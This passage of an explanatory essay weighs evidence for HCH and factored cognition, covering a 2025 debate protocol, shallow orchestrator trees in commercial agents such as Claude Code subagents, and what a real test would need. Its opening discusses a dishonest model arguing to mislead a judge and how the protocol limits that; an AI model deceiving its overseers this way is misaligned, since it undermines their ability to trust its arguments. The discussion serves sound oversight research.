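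A protocol from 2025 removes the need to find the flaw. One model splits a claim into subclaims, and the other only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. A dishonest model that does not know where its own flaw is cannot reliably tell which estimates are wrong, so it gains nothing from the argument. But an honest model is sure to be rewarded only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates do not overturn the conclusion. An argument based on many independent pieces of evidence can be stable, but a chain in which every step must be right, such as the solution to the Hanoi puzzle, is not. The protocol is therefore better at protecting against dishonest arguments than at rewarding long honest ones, and it is not known how many real questions have stable arguments.

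None of the 2024 and 2025 systems had a debater trying to mislead the judge. An orchestrator faces a milder version of the problem when it receives ten plausible reports and information from another source shows that their conclusion is wrong, but it cannot tell which report contains the mistake.

### Shallow trees and strong roots

Developers use shallow trees, usually with the best model at the top. This can be read as evidence against HCH. Companies have a strong motive to replace expensive models with many cheap calls, and Yan names rising costs as one reason for Cognition's interest in multi-agent systems. If deep trees of limited nodes could do the work of a stronger model, someone should have profited from them by now. But Yan dismisses large networks of negotiating agents as mostly a distraction, and recommends a manager that splits the work and combines the results. Researchers who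 tried deeper recursion found large gains on only a few of their tests. According to rickhigh, in *Claude Code and Agent SDK Subagents*, Claude Code now lets subagents start their own subagents, down to five levels. This shows some demand for deeper trees, but not that users reach the fifth level or benefit from it.

The other reading is that none of these systems tested HCH. Their developers wanted fast and affordable answers, and every added level makes the system slower and more expensive. The nodes are also much less limited than Ought's workers, who had 15 minutes each. When a single node can read dozens of sources, developers have little reason to build a deep tree, whether or not a deep tree of smaller nodes would work.

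In online discussions, people who write about AI alignment have compared language-model agents to HCH. Some expect both HCH and agents that delegate to fail because good ways to divide a new problem are rare and hard to find, even for people. They point to large organizations, where departments work badly together although most employees mean well. Others reply that organizations, despite the waste, achieve things that no individual could.

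The commercial evidence is some evidence against the claim that current models can serve as the nodes of a deep tree at a reasonable price. It is much weaker evidence against HCH, whose nodes are careful people and whose size has no limit. A real test would keep the nodes small, let the tree grow, and use problems with no familiar method of solution. If accuracy kept rising as the tree grew, that would be evidence for factored cognition. The multiplication experiment comes closest to this test, but it varied the number of votes at a fixed depth and used a problem that people have known how to split for centuries.
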